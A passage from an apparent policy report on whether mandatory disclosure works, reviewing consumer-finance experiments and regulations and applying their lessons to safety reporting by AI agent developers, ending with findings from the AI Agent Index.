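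Savings accounts avoid most of this difficulty. British banks often pay long-standing customers a lower rate than they advertise to new customers on a nearly identical account. Moving to the better account at the same bank takes about 15 minutes and has no other drawback. *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure* (Adams, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) reports five trials with 124,000 savers at five British institutions, run in partnership with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. The average saver could have gained about $190 in the first year by moving.

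The researchers counted people as having switched if they converted or closed the account, or withdrew at least 95% of the money, usually within four weeks.

| What the institution added | Change in share who switched (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Box on the front page of the annual statement | +1.9 |
| Box on the back of a letter about a rate cut | No detectable effect |
| Pre-filled switching form and prepaid envelope | +9 |
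| Email reminder of a rate cut | +5.3 |
| Text reminder of a rate cut, at the same institution | +4.2 |
| Text reminder of a rate cut, at another institution | +1.6 |

The form, which needed little more than a signature, had by far the largest effect, raising switching from 3% to 12%. The comparison group in that trial also received a letter showing the better rates, so the extra nine points came from removing paperwork rather than from disclosure. Nearly nine in ten customers who received both the information and the form still did not switch.

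The box on the back of the letter had no measurable effect, although the letter announced a rate cut about two months away and some versions of the box included the saver's own potential gain in pounds. The box's position may explain why the result differed from that of the front-page trial, but the two trials involved different banks and circumstances, and customers were not randomly assigned between them. Surveys after the trials make the explanation plausible. About 40% of the customers interviewed didn't remember the statement or letter. Of those who did, 60% in the front-page trial and 75% in the back-page trial said they had skimmed it or stopped after the first page.

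The front-page trial randomly assigned savers to see different wordings. A general suggestion to shop around raised switching by 0.9 percentage points. Naming the best rate at the saver's own bank raised it by 2.9 points, but adding competitors' rates reduced the gain to 1.8. Adams and colleagues think the extra options may have discouraged savers from switching. If so, some savers were overloaded by the information in just one box.

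Reminders worked about twice as well just before a rate cut as at other times, even though savers would have lost very little by waiting a few weeks. The approaching date seems to have given people a reason to act immediately.

The surveys also found that customers who received the front-page box were more likely to know that their bank offered a better rate, but no more likely to report thinking about switching or looking for other accounts. Many expected the gain to be small and the process tedious. Most people who switched found the search at least as easy as they had expected, and over 80% were satisfied with their decision, compared with fewer than half of those who stayed.

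Adams and colleagues see these expectations as a lasting problem, because people who have learned that most notices are a waste of time will skip the next one, even if it could earn them $190. This gives some experimental support to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument about accumulation, though the trials didn't vary how many other notices people received. A short trial could also underestimate the effect of a reform that gradually taught customers to expect useful letters.

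### What the changes were worth

The gains look smaller when converted to money. The British disclosures raised switching by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which is worth about $1.30 per customer contacted if each additional switcher gained $190. The overconfidence warning reduced Mexican cardholders' debt by roughly 125 pesos from an average of about 17,800, which would save them around 5 pesos a month in interest while the effect lasted. The fee page for index funds was worth between $21 and $55 on a $10,000 investment.

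The payday envelopes worked better. Customers whose envelopes showed the dollar comparison borrowed an average of $55 less in each pay period. At the lender's prices, that would save them $8 or $9 in fees each time, provided they didn't borrow the money elsewhere. Bertrand and Morse point out that an envelope costs almost nothing to print, so even a modest effect may justify it. In both this experiment and the fee-page experiment, the researchers picked out one cost, converted it into dollars and put it beside the alternatives. The Mexican notice gave customers their interest rate and left them to do the conversion and comparison themselves.

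These figures rest on the assumption that a better choice leads to a better financial result, which isn't always true. The FCA also supported trials on credit card repayment. In one, Benedict Guttman-Kenney, Paul Adams and colleagues studied customers who were setting up automatic monthly payments. For some customers, the card company made the option of paying only the minimum less prominent. These customers were much more likely to choose a fixed monthly payment, but their debts did not fall noticeably over the following months. The fixed amounts were often only a little above the minimum, some customers set up no automatic payment at all, and others cut back on the extra payments they had been making by hand.

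That trial changed the layout of a choice rather than what customers knew, but researchers testing notices can make the same error if they stop measuring at the first change in behaviour. A change that improves one account can also worsen another. Adams and colleagues cite research by Paolina Medina, who found that prompting people to pay down their card debt could lead them to overdraw their bank accounts and pay fees they would otherwise have avoided. A lender that looked only at card payments would have seen the improvement but not the overdraft fees.

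### Who wrote the notices

In all these experiments, the people who designed the notices wanted readers to use them. Lacko and Pappalardo wrote their own mortgage form. Beshears and colleagues prepared the fund summaries from the SEC's sample, and had to discard the results of 125 participants because of errors in their materials. In Mexico, the bank wanted the messages to work because it hoped to reduce late payment.

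The payday lender had more to lose, since it would make fewer loans if the envelopes worked. It agreed to the trial anyway, but 23 of the 100 stores originally selected dropped out, usually because the manager decided to. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, welcomed the results but objected that the trial held the lender's behaviour fixed. If a lender had to hand out such envelopes permanently and lost about one loan in nine as a result, it could train its staff to explain the figures away or surround them with advertising. Adams and colleagues similarly conclude from the box on the back of the letter that a firm can comply with a disclosure rule and still put the notice where few people will look, unless the regulator specifies every detail.

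None of the trials let a firm choose to publish nothing. In the worked example of agents' safety scores, the trials help estimate what share of buyers would ignore a published score. They don't help estimate what publishing would cost the developer, because the researchers and their partners had accepted the cost of disclosure before any customer saw one.

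## Experiments on people who decide what to disclose

Other researchers have studied how people choose what to disclose, which those trials left out. They give one person private information, pay that person more if someone else judges the information favorably, and record what the person passes on. The information is usually a number in a game, but players can hide it or make it hard to read.

### Silence about bad numbers

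Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling with a two-player game. The sender sees a secret number and either reveals it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess. The sender earns more for a higher guess, whatever the true number. In the comparison with AI agents, the number stands for how safe an agent is, and the guess for how safe buyers think it is.

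Under full unravelling, only senders with the lowest number would stay silent. In the experiment, senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. The researchers also asked the players what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were right on average. Senders with bad numbers mostly kept quiet because they correctly expected receivers to be lenient.

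Unlike the bank customers who threw away a notice, these receivers knew that the sender had said nothing, but they overestimated the sender anyway. In the worked example of agents' safety scores, that mistake is enough to keep some developers silent even when publishing is free. If half the buyers assume that a silent developer has an average score, developers who score below about 33 don't publish.

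The problem was largely solved when players learned the true number after every round, because they then moved towards full disclosure. Buyers of AI agents seldom get such feedback. A person whose browser agent never encounters a hostile web page doesn't learn how it would have behaved, and a company may not find out that an agent leaked a file. Buyers get closer to the feedback the players had if they attack several agents themselves before choosing one.

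### Compulsory reports that are hard to read

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) then removed the sender's option to stay silent. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could choose how many figures the report contained, from 1 to 20. A computer picked figures between −10 and 10 that added up to the number. A sender with a 3 could show the receiver "3", or choose five figures and show something like 7, −4, 9, −10 and 1. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the number.

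In the main version of the experiment, 294 people, mostly undergraduates, each played 30 rounds and switched between the two roles at random. Senders chose a report of at least 15 figures more than 72% of the time when the number was 1 or 2, and a report of five figures or fewer about as often when it was 9 or 10. Receivers overestimated a 1 by an average of 1.2 and underestimated a 10 by 0.4, so senders with low numbers benefited from long reports.

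When asked afterwards how long a report senders had typically chosen for each number, receivers gave answers close to the truth. If they had ignored the figures in a long report and relied only on those beliefs, they would have guessed about 2.5 on average. Their average guess was actually 4.2, and the true average was 3.7. They seem to have trusted their arithmetic too much. In a test of four similar sums, 42% of participants believed they had got them all right, but only 34% had.

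The 2018 draft of *Complex Disclosure* therefore attributes the receivers' mistakes to overconfidence. The published 2022 version allows that receivers may instead have been naive about why senders wrote long reports. The right remedy depends on the explanation. A warning that long documents are often used to hide bad news might help a naive reader, but an overconfident reader already knows that and needs a summary or a calculator.

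Feedback helped much less than in the silence game. Players learned the true number after every round, and receivers became somewhat warier of long reports. But in the last ten rounds, senders whose number was 5 or below still chose reports averaging more than ten figures.

This is the main experimental reason to think that a duty to publish could lead people who would have stayed silent to write complex reports instead. But it comes from comparing two separate experiments, since nobody randomly assigned players to a voluntary or a compulsory game. Receivers also learned a great deal from the compulsory reports. Their median guess was correct for each of the ten numbers. When the number was 1, their average guess was about 2.2, whereas a receiver who had no report and assumed an average sender would have guessed 5.5. Even a badly written report is much more useful than no report to a reader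 who cares about an agent's failure rate.

In about 16% of the rounds in which the number was 3 or lower, the sender still gave a short, clear report and lost money by doing so. This share didn't fall with experience. Jin and colleagues found some evidence that these players were being honest on principle. As receivers, the same people tended to guess one too high after a short report, as if to reward the sender's candour.

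The long reports in the game contained no more information than a single figure, so their length could only make them harder to understand. A long system card, by contrast, may describe more tests. Real company reports also follow a less regular pattern than the laboratory ones. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* finds that their complexity doesn't rise steadily as a firm's performance gets worse.

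### Advisers who must reveal a conflict

A duty to disclose can also change people's other behavior. The best-known experiments concern conflicts of interest, where an adviser gains if the client makes a bad decision.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the estimates were high. Those who had to disclose this gave more exaggerated advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. The researchers suggest two reasons for the greater exaggeration. Advisers may feel entitled to exaggerate once the client has been warned (moral licensing), or they may inflate their advice because they expect the client to discount it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers,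 reports further studies of both mechanisms.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, repeated the result with a simpler task. Advisers knew that 409 of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in. Their clients, who saw only nine of the dots, earned $5 for an estimate within 10 of the right answer. The adviser earned $5 if the client's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. On average, advisers gave figures that were 29 too high when they didn't have to disclose this conflict of interest and 92 too high when they did. Clients who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, yet their estimates were 100 too high on average, compared with 14 for clients who didn't know.

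One explanation is that people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain describes a study in which people calculated a meaningless "date" from their own phone number and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The meaningless date strongly influenced their guesses.

Sah and Loewenstein then let advisers reject the conflict of interest. Advisers could keep the $10 reward for a large overestimate or choose instead to be paid $5 if the client's estimate was accurate. The researchers ran this experiment with residents of Pittsburgh, then repeated it with alumni of a university and added a group who could choose whether to disclose.

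| Disclosure rule | Pittsburgh residents who accepted the conflict | Alumni who accepted the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 63% | 39% |
| Compulsory disclosure | 33% | 16% |
| Adviser decides | Not tested | 23% |

In Pittsburgh, 35% of clients got the answer right under mandatory disclosure, compared with 14% without it. Advisers who refused a conflict of interest earned less than those who accepted one, and most who refused gave an ethical reason. Those who accepted gave biased advice, but disclosure no longer made that advice worse.

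Voluntary disclosure worked almost as well as mandatory disclosure among the alumni. This seems to conflict with the silence game, but in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment, clients received a message if their adviser chose not to disclose, and advisers knew this in advance. A person who downloads a browser agent gets no such message when its developer has published no test of how the agent handles hostile instructions. A public register with a blank space beside the developer's name would be closer to the experiment, provided that buyers looked at it.

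The encouraging result only partly applies to agent developers. An adviser with nothing to declare has given up the conflict of interest, which is what the client needs. But a developer may have no bad results to declare either because it fixed the fault or because it never looked for one. Cain warns that people may avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure duty, even at some disadvantage to themselves. If a law made developers publish whatever tests they happened to run, they could still avoid disclosing faults by not testing for them. Specifying the test in the law would leave them to choose between repairing the agent and publishing a poor result.

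Later research gives further reason to expect reactions to disclosure to vary. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) reports several experiments with money at stake. Disclosure made advice less biased when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and more biased when they thought it was to look after themselves. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) questions many of the favourable results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The dot experiments fit that description, because the advisers had been told the right answer. Developers who sincerely believe that their agent is safe have no lie to be ashamed of, and a duty to disclose may do little to make them question that belief.

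### How far the results reach

In the complexity game, a player could earn at most about 73 cents in a round. Advisers in the dot experiments played for at most $10. Larger sums would give readers more reason to check a report and senders more reason to obscure it, so it isn't clear which way the small stakes bias the results. But a developer that might lose a large contract by publishing a bad result faces a harder choice than a student who gives up a few cents by being honest.

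The players also had only one number to report. A sender with several can reveal only the flattering ones, and readers then have to work out what the selection implies. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* examines this problem. An agent developer could publish a good score for refusing harmful requests and leave out its score on hostile web pages. It could also choose easy attacks, or write a vague safety framework and revise it without telling anyone. The senders in the complexity game could do none of this, because the computer ensured that their figures added up to the true number. In this respect, a developer could probably hide more while obeying a disclosure law than the experiment suggests.

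Publishing was free in both of Jin and colleagues' games, and nobody could sue. Lenient readers were almost the only reason left to withhold a number, so the cause of silence was easy to identify. The silence game can therefore show that readers' limits are enough to keep people quiet, but not how much of agent developers' silence they explain. Lawyers could also make complexity less informative. If every developer's lawyers insist on two hundred pages, safe and unsafe developers will publish equally long documents, and readers can no longer treat length as a warning.

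The receivers knew that every sender knew the secret number, so they were wrong to be lenient when a sender stayed silent. The same leniency is more excusable in buyers of AI agents, because a developer who stays silent may have run no tests.

The receivers in the complexity game were no older than 25 and had a minute to add up as many as 20 figures. A professional auditor with a spreadsheet would make almost none of their mistakes. Finding out which attacks a developer left out of its tests is harder than arithmetic, but an expert is still far more likely than a layperson to notice what is missing. Experts may not always make the effort, though. *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity* (Qu, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which players did better by matching what others did. Players who could understand a disclosure were less likely to analyse it when they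 expected that others wouldn't understand it. Investors often have the same incentive, because they profit by anticipating one another. A hospital choosing an agent to handle patient records has much less reason to care whether other buyers have read the report.

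## What happened when consumer finance laws changed

A change in the law tests disclosure more severely than an experiment does, because firms have years to respond by retraining staff, renaming a fee or raising another price. Legislators don't choose at random whom a law covers, so economists compare the customers or products it covers with similar ones it happened to leave out.

### Fee limits and a repayment notice

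In 2009, Congress passed the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act, or CARD Act, which restricted several credit card fees. It also required banks to show on monthly statements how long customers would take to clear their debt with minimum payments alone and how much they would pay in total, alongside the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months.

The Act covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which are very similar. At most banks, the same units issue both and screen applicants for both by their personal credit scores. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, followed 160 million accounts of both kinds at the eight largest US banks from 2008 to 2012. They measured how much more fees fell on consumer cards than on business cards. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that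 without the Act, fees on the two kinds of card would have kept moving together as they had before.

| | Fee limits | Repayment notice |
|---|---|---|
| Main change | Fees fell by 1.6% of the average balance | The share of accounts paying at about the 36-month rate rose from 5.3% to 5.7% |
| Saving per account each year | $22.58, averaged over all accounts | About $24 for each account that switched |
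| Saving nationwide each year | $11.9 billion | $57 million, on generous assumptions |
| Who had to act | Banks | Customers |

Borrowers with credit scores below 660 gained most from the fee limits, saving about $58 per account a year, while the rest saved less than $8. More than half of the saving for borrowers below 660 came from fees for exceeding the credit limit, which banks could now charge only if the customer had agreed to them in advance. Banks mostly kept approving purchases over the limit but stopped charging fees for them. Late fees fell because the usual charge dropped from $40 to $25, or to $35 for customers who had recently paid late. Customers paid late about as often as they would have without the new limits, so almost all of the change was in what banks did.

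The banking industry argued that the Act had pushed up interest rates and made credit harder to get. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of either, though their margin of error is wide enough that banks could have recovered up to 61% of the lost fees from weaker borrowers through higher interest. The bank in the earlier example of hidden late fees only broke even, so a limit on those fees would have forced it to raise some other price. Real banks evidently earned profits that could shrink instead.

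The estimate for the repayment notice is less certain. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't tell whether the customers who moved to the 36-month payment had previously been paying less or more. To reach $57 million, they assumed that all of them had been paying nothing, which raises the estimate. But they also ignored how savings build up as a debt shrinks. If the same customers kept up the higher payments for a year, each would save roughly $150, and the national total would be about $370 million, still only about 3% of the saving from the fee limits.

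Many customers probably never saw the notice, because people who bank online rarely open their monthly statements and many banks put the notice nowhere else. The result is a fair measure of what the law achieved, but a more prominent notice might have done better.

### Annual summaries and text alerts

British banks tried an even less frequent document, an annual summary of what a customer's current account had cost. The major banks agreed to send it after the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's competition regulator, studied the market in 2008. The agreement was voluntary, so the summaries weren't strictly mandated disclosure, but customers received them without asking, as they would a compulsory notice.

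*Message received?* (Hunt, Kelly and Garavito, 2015) examined 30 months of records for 500,000 customers of one large bank and less detailed data from a second. The banks timed each summary to the anniversary of the account's opening, so some customers got their first one months before others. The month in which people open an account has little to do with how they use an overdraft, so customers still waiting for a summary make a good comparison group.

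At the first bank, the summaries had no detectable effect on overdraft charges, account balances or moves to another bank. At the second, charges rose by 5p a month, but Hunt and colleagues suspect this reflects a flaw in the data. The summaries increased the share of customers who changed to another account at the same bank from about 7% a year to 8%. Most of this increase came from people with "packaged" accounts, which bundle in extras such as insurance. The increase lasted about four months, and the second year's summary had no such effect. In a survey by the Office of Fair Trading, only 26% of respondents said they had received a summary, although about 58% of account holders had.

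Text alerts and mobile banking apps spread at around the same time. Customers who signed up for alerts paid 6% less in charges for unarranged overdrafts, which occur when people overdraw without first agreeing a limit with the bank. Those who signed up for the app paid 8% less. Customers with both paid 24% less, which is more than the two separate effects combined, probably because the alert warns them that money is short and the app lets them transfer money in before the charge applies.

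The evidence that summaries failed is stronger than the evidence that alerts worked, because customers chose whether to sign up for alerts. Many did so after a run of charges, and some of them would have become more careful anyway. Hunt and colleagues compared customers with their own earlier records and allowed separately for the months around sign-up. This accounts for lasting differences between customers, but not for someone who signs up for alerts as part of a decision to sort out her finances. The second bank provides a check on this, because many of its customers installed a new app as soon as it came out, so the bank's timetable largely determined when they started using it. Their charges fell by 5%.

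The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be a message that the agent is about to use the customer's bank account on an unfamiliar website, with a button to stop it. A developer could build this without publishing any test results. The most successful form of disclosure in the British study was a product feature, and an audit that only counts safety documents would miss features of this kind.

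### The overdraft opt-in

US regulators took a different approach to overdrafts. From 2010, banks could charge for overdrafts on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases only if the customer had opted in. Customers who did nothing would not pay these fees. Regulators modelled the rule on retirement saving, where some employers had begun to enrol new staff automatically and let them opt out. In one study, automatic enrolment raised participation to over 85%, nearly double the earlier rate.

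Lauren Willis argues in *When Nudges Fail* (2013) that the overdraft rule had limited effects because the banks opposed it. Employers and pension providers generally benefit when more staff save, but banks stood to lose a great deal of money from the overdraft rule. In a 2006 government study, the typical card overdraft was about $20 and the typical fee was $27, which is an APR of more than 7,000% for a customer who repaid within a week. Overdraft fees on cards and cash machines cost Americans an estimated $20 billion in 2009. The 14% of customers who overdrew most often paid over 90% of all overdraft fees, so a bank could keep most of its overdraft income by persuading a fairly small group to opt in.

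The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) and the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, describe the banks' methods in their joint report, *Disclosure: Why it shouldn't be the default* (2019). Banks added opt-in buttons to cash machines, posted employees beside them and telephoned customers who were likely to overdraw. They gave the overdraft service names such as "account protector" and told people that most other customers had signed up. In a 2013 blog post about the research, Willis adds that banks made declining the service more trouble than signing up.

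The CARD Act also required banks to get a customer's agreement before charging a fee for exceeding a credit limit, but in this case the fees almost disappeared. One possible reason is that banks had less to gain from a sales campaign, because the Act allowed only one such fee per billing cycle, whereas a customer with an overdrawn bank account could run up several in a day.

Willis's verdict on the overdraft rule is also in dispute. Sarin (2019), in *Making Consumer Finance Work*, used data from every bank and zip code in the United States and concluded that the overdraft and credit card reforms both made consumers better off. Both accounts can be right if banks persuaded many of their heaviest overdraft users to opt back into coverage, while other customers kept the rule's protection and saved money.

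Sarin also found that a third reform, a limit on what banks could charge shops for debit card payments, left consumers worse off, so price limits don't always work better than disclosure. In a related paper, Sarin prefers a text message sent just before a penalty fee to the bans that Willis and others propose. Such a message is simple and arrives close to the decision, so it avoids much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism. The British results support sending such messages, provided customers don't have to sign up for them.

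### Enforcement of Truth in Lending

Banks got around the overdraft rule legally. Lenders can also ignore a disclosure rule if nobody is likely to punish them, and this may hide the good the rule would do if they followed it.

A lender might advertise a $1,000 loan as "12 payments of $100" without mentioning the interest rate. The APR is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month, but a borrower might guess 20% because the interest totals $200. In a 2007 draft, Stango and Zinman write that most consumers substantially underestimate the rate when they have to infer it from the payments.

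The published version, *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation, and Market Outcomes* (2011), tests whether lenders exploit the mistake. Enforcement of the Truth in Lending Act was stronger for some types of lender than for others, and it changed over time. Stango and Zinman compared the interest rates paid by households that made larger and smaller errors in estimating interest. They also compared loans within the same household to separate the effect of enforcement from other differences between borrowers. Households that made larger errors paid higher rates, and weak enforcement substantially widened the gap.

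Stango and Zinman's study is some of the best evidence that mandatory disclosure can protect customers who are poor at arithmetic. Borrowers don't need to know how the APR is calculated to see that 35% is more than 20%. Because the study measures prices, it can't fully separate the effect of borrowers choosing better from the effect of lenders no longer trying to overcharge them. Stango and Zinman attribute more of the change to lenders, because a lender that has to state the rate finds it harder to identify customers who would underestimate it.

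When a study finds that a required notice had no effect, the reason may be that firms didn't follow the rule. This is a reason to check whether AI developers comply with the new disclosure laws before judging the laws' effects.

### Standard loans in Chile

Chile introduced one reform that required lenders to disclose more about consumer loans and another that standardised the contracts. Kulkarni, Iberti and Truffa studied both in *Removing the Fine Print* (2023). They used regression discontinuity, which compares loans just inside a rule's cutoff with loans just outside it. These loans are otherwise much alike, so a sudden change in results at the cutoff probably comes from the rule.

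Standard contracts reduced late payment by about 40%, far more than any of the notices above did. Standardisation both informs people better and limits the fees a firm can charge. *Removing the Fine Print* points out that a fee can't surprise customers if the firm isn't allowed to charge it. A borrower with a standard loan is safer even if she reads nothing, because the lender has fewer ways to hide a cost. The US credit card table, by contrast, standardises only how the price is described, so banks can still set their own fees.

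Kulkarni and colleagues also conclude that one type of regulation doesn't suit all borrowers. In a separate study, *Financial Education, Disclosure Policy and Credit Market Outcomes*, Montoya, Noton and Solis (2018) found that the benefits of Chile's disclosure policy were uneven. They combined data on people's financial knowledge with records of all loans in the country. After the policy began, a gap of 0.9 percentage points, about 5% of the average rate, opened between the interest rates of financially educated and uneducated borrowers.

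A price gap doesn't show whether uneducated borrowers paid more than before or only missed out on a reduction. Either way, the informed borrowers didn't bring the price down for everyone. Lenders can quote each borrower a different rate, so they could offer lower rates to those who compared offers and keep charging the others more. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warned of this outcome, in which careful readers protect only themselves.

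Truth in Lending seems to have had the opposite effect, since stronger enforcement narrowed the gap between more and less capable borrowers. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in country, period and measure of ability. But together they rule out any general claim that disclosure helps only sophisticated consumers or always helps those who need it most.

For AI agents, the closest parallel to a standard contract would be a fixed limit on what the product can do, such as a rule that no agent may send money without the user's approval. Buyers would benefit from such a limit without reading a report. The limit would work only if it covered the main dangers, and regulators know far more about how a loan can go wrong than about how an agent can.

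### The regulators' retreat from disclosure

According to *The Long History of Truth in Lending*, US lawmakers spent decades combining disclosure with direct controls on the price of credit. Policymakers came to treat disclosure as a substitute for those controls only after they eroded in the late 1970s and 1980s. The original supporters of Truth in Lending had not intended that substitution. Some of what critics call the law's failure is disclosure's failure to protect borrowers as price limits had.

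The joint report by ASIC and the AFM, which covers a decade of cases from several countries, is the clearest sign that regulators have changed their minds about disclosure. In one case, the Netherlands required credit advertisements to carry the slogan "Caution! Borrowing money costs money". The AFM first measured whether people remembered the warning. Within six months, more than 80% of the Dutch population could recite it, and in 2009 the AFM declared it a success. When the AFM later tested whether the warning affected behaviour, it found no short-term effect on how often people clicked on advertisements or on the loans for which they requested quotes.

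In Australia, payday lenders had to put a warning on their websites. Some placed it at the bottom of the page, where applicants didn't need to scroll, or showed it only after people had typed in their contact details. But moving the warning might not have helped much. Borrowers who were interviewed largely understood that the loans were expensive, and took them because they needed money urgently and had few other options.

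Some notices did harm. Research by Jialan Wang and Benjamin Keys on the CARD Act's repayment notice found that some customers who had been paying their whole balance began to pay less after they saw the monthly payment that would clear it in 36 months. In the Netherlands, the financial markets regulator (AFM) checks that a prospectus is complete, consistent and clear, but not that it is true. Yet in 2016, 43% of retail investors thought AFM approval meant that the information was correct, up from a third in 2012. A government register of AI safety documents could create the same false confidence if the agency that runs it only checks that developers have filled in every section.

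ASIC and the AFM chose their cases to illustrate the limits of disclosure, and they accept that the findings of each case can't be generalised. Their report is therefore good evidence of how notices fail, but not of how often. They conclude that disclosure is "necessary, but not sufficient". Journalists, competitors and advisers can use the disclosed information to compare products, regulators can use it to monitor the market, and customers can refer to it in a dispute. ASIC (2019) was blunter in its press release, which said it was time to stop relying on disclosure as the default form of consumer protection.

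Britain has since moved more of the responsibility to firms. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has applied to products on sale, requires firms to communicate in a way that customers can understand and, where appropriate, to test whether customers understand. Under the American credit card rules, by contrast, a bank that uses the official form properly has complied even if nobody understands it.

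The same thinking lies behind two later reforms. In 2025, the Treasury proposed to repeal most of the detailed notice requirements in the Consumer Credit Act of 1974 and let the FCA replace them with rules that are easier to update. That December, the FCA published final rules to replace the standard key information documents that Britain had inherited from EU law for funds and similar investments. Firms will write a "product summary" instead. They must still give certain figures on costs and risk, but they have more freedom in how they present the information.

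Firms that want their customers to understand could probably use that freedom to improve on the standard document, but others now have more room to make it worse. In an AFM experiment with 384 Dutch investors, one of three bonds was at least as good as the others in every respect. Of those who received the standard three-page key information document, 34% put all their money into the best bond, compared with 24% of those who had a four-page summary prospectus, so even with the standard document, most people chose badly.

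Testing a disclosure on consumers won't necessarily reveal how they will use it. ASIC used consumer tests to refine a one-page "dashboard" for Australian pension funds. Later experiments by Hazel Bateman and colleagues found that about three-quarters of participants ignored its risk information when choosing. The most influential item was a pie chart of the fund's investments, which many people seem to have used as a rough guide to spreading their money evenly. People can understand every item on a page and still base their decision on the wrong one. Hunt and colleagues recommend that regulators test notices in advance where they can and, where they can't, study what customers do afterwards.

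### What counts as failure

The word "failure" covers several different results. Britain's annual summaries had almost no effect. The CARD Act's repayment notice had a small effect, which looks poor mainly because the fee limits in the same law achieved so much more. If the notice saves customers even a few million dollars a year, it may well be worth the cost of printing it. In Chile, the gap between borrowers widened after disclosure, a change that an average would hide. Under the overdraft opt-in rule, customers could have benefited by doing nothing, but banks worked to get them to opt in.

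Notices usually have a weak average effect on customers. Results were better when a message arrived just before a charge, when regulators enforced the rule, or when the law standardised the contract. Each of these measures depends on more than how a document is written. An alert depends on a product that lets people act on it, enforcement on a regulator willing to punish firms, and a standard contract on limits to what the firm can sell. If a law required agent developers to publish safety reports but provided none of these conditions, its effect on ordinary customers would be closer to that of the annual summary than to that of the Chilean loan.

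## Audits of what AI developers publish about capabilities and safety

Until recently, AI developers could mostly decide for themselves what to publish. Two academic projects have recorded what they published: the AI Agent Index covers agents, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the companies that make the underlying models. Both find that developers publish less about safety than about what their products can do, but the size of the gap depends on whether the auditors count only test results or any description of the product.

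### Two editions of the AI Agent Index

For the first edition, Casper and colleagues filled in a card with 33 fields for each of 67 agents, using what was public at the end of 2024. They sent drafts to the developers, and 36% replied. They found documentation for 47 agents (70.1%) and published code for 33 (49.3%). On safety, they found a formal policy for 13 agents (19.4%), information about the developer's own safety evaluations for 5 (7.5%) and about outside evaluations for 6 (9%).

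The 70.1% for documentation is hard to compare with the 7.5% for safety evaluations. Documentation can be little more than instructions, which a developer has to publish if it wants customers to be able to use the product, while a safety evaluation is optional and has to be run before there is anything to publish. Universities also raised the figure for code considerably. They built 18 of the agents and released code for 16, while companies released code for only 17 of their 49.

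The second edition, by Staufer and colleagues, covers fewer agents in more depth. Its 30 agents are 12 chat assistants that can use tools, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise agents, which businesses set up to handle work such as sales and customer support. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and a colleague reviewed every entry. They used only public information and ran no tests.

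Eight of the fields concern safety, and the researchers found no information for 135 of these 240 entries (56%). They report figures for seven of the eight fields, and the table shows how many of the 30 agents had no information in each. Some of these counts are 30 minus the number of agents that did have information.

| Safety field | Agents with nothing found |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety evaluations | 25 |
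| Testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Sandboxing (confining the agent to a sealed-off part of a computer) | 21 |
| Scheme for reporting security flaws | 12 |
| Protections against harmful actions | 9 |
| Known incidents | 22 |
| Capability benchmarks | 21 |

The last two rows don't measure missing safety disclosures. An agent may have no known incidents because nothing has gone wrong, and a capability benchmark measures how well it does its job. Staufer and colleagues found information in only one of the eight safety fields for Manus, a general-purpose agent. They also list Manus among the agents with known incidents, so its only entry is apparently a report of something that went wrong. Without the incident and benchmark fields, the share of blanks falls to about 51%. It is 80% for the two fields for safety test results.

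Of the index's 1,350 entries, 227 were blank. Outside the safety fields, 92 of 1,110 entries were blank, or about 8%. The published numbers don't fit together perfectly, however. The seven fields in the table account for 133 of the 135 safety blanks, which leaves only two for the eighth field, the types of risk the developer evaluated. Yet the paper mentions system cards covering such risks for only seven agents. A passing reference to a risk may have been enough to fill the field, or the counts may follow slightly different rules. If the field was blank for the other 23 agents, the share of blanks outside safety would be about 6%, so safety entries were blank more often either way.

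A low share of blanks outside safety is limited evidence of openness, because those fields include the product's name, price and website. Four of the fields, such as the number of people searching for the product, record facts the researchers looked up to decide which agents to include. Developers disclosed less about how their agents treat other people. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented default for telling people that they are dealing with an AI. For 16, they found no clear statement of how the agent behaves on websites that restrict bots.

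The two editions can't show whether disclosure is improving. In each edition, developers had published information about internal safety evaluations for five agents, which was 7.5% of the first sample and 17% of the second. But the second sample favoured well-known products and large companies, which are more likely to have staff who work on safety.

The second edition of the AI Agent Index lists four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The index's *Further Details* page classes 13 agents as highly autonomous and reports that only these four have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

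### Claude Code, Comet and Breeze

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is the only one of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index with information in all eight safety fields. According to the index's *Claude Code* page, it has read-only permission by default and must ask before it edits files or runs commands. It can write only to the folder where the user started it and any subfolders.

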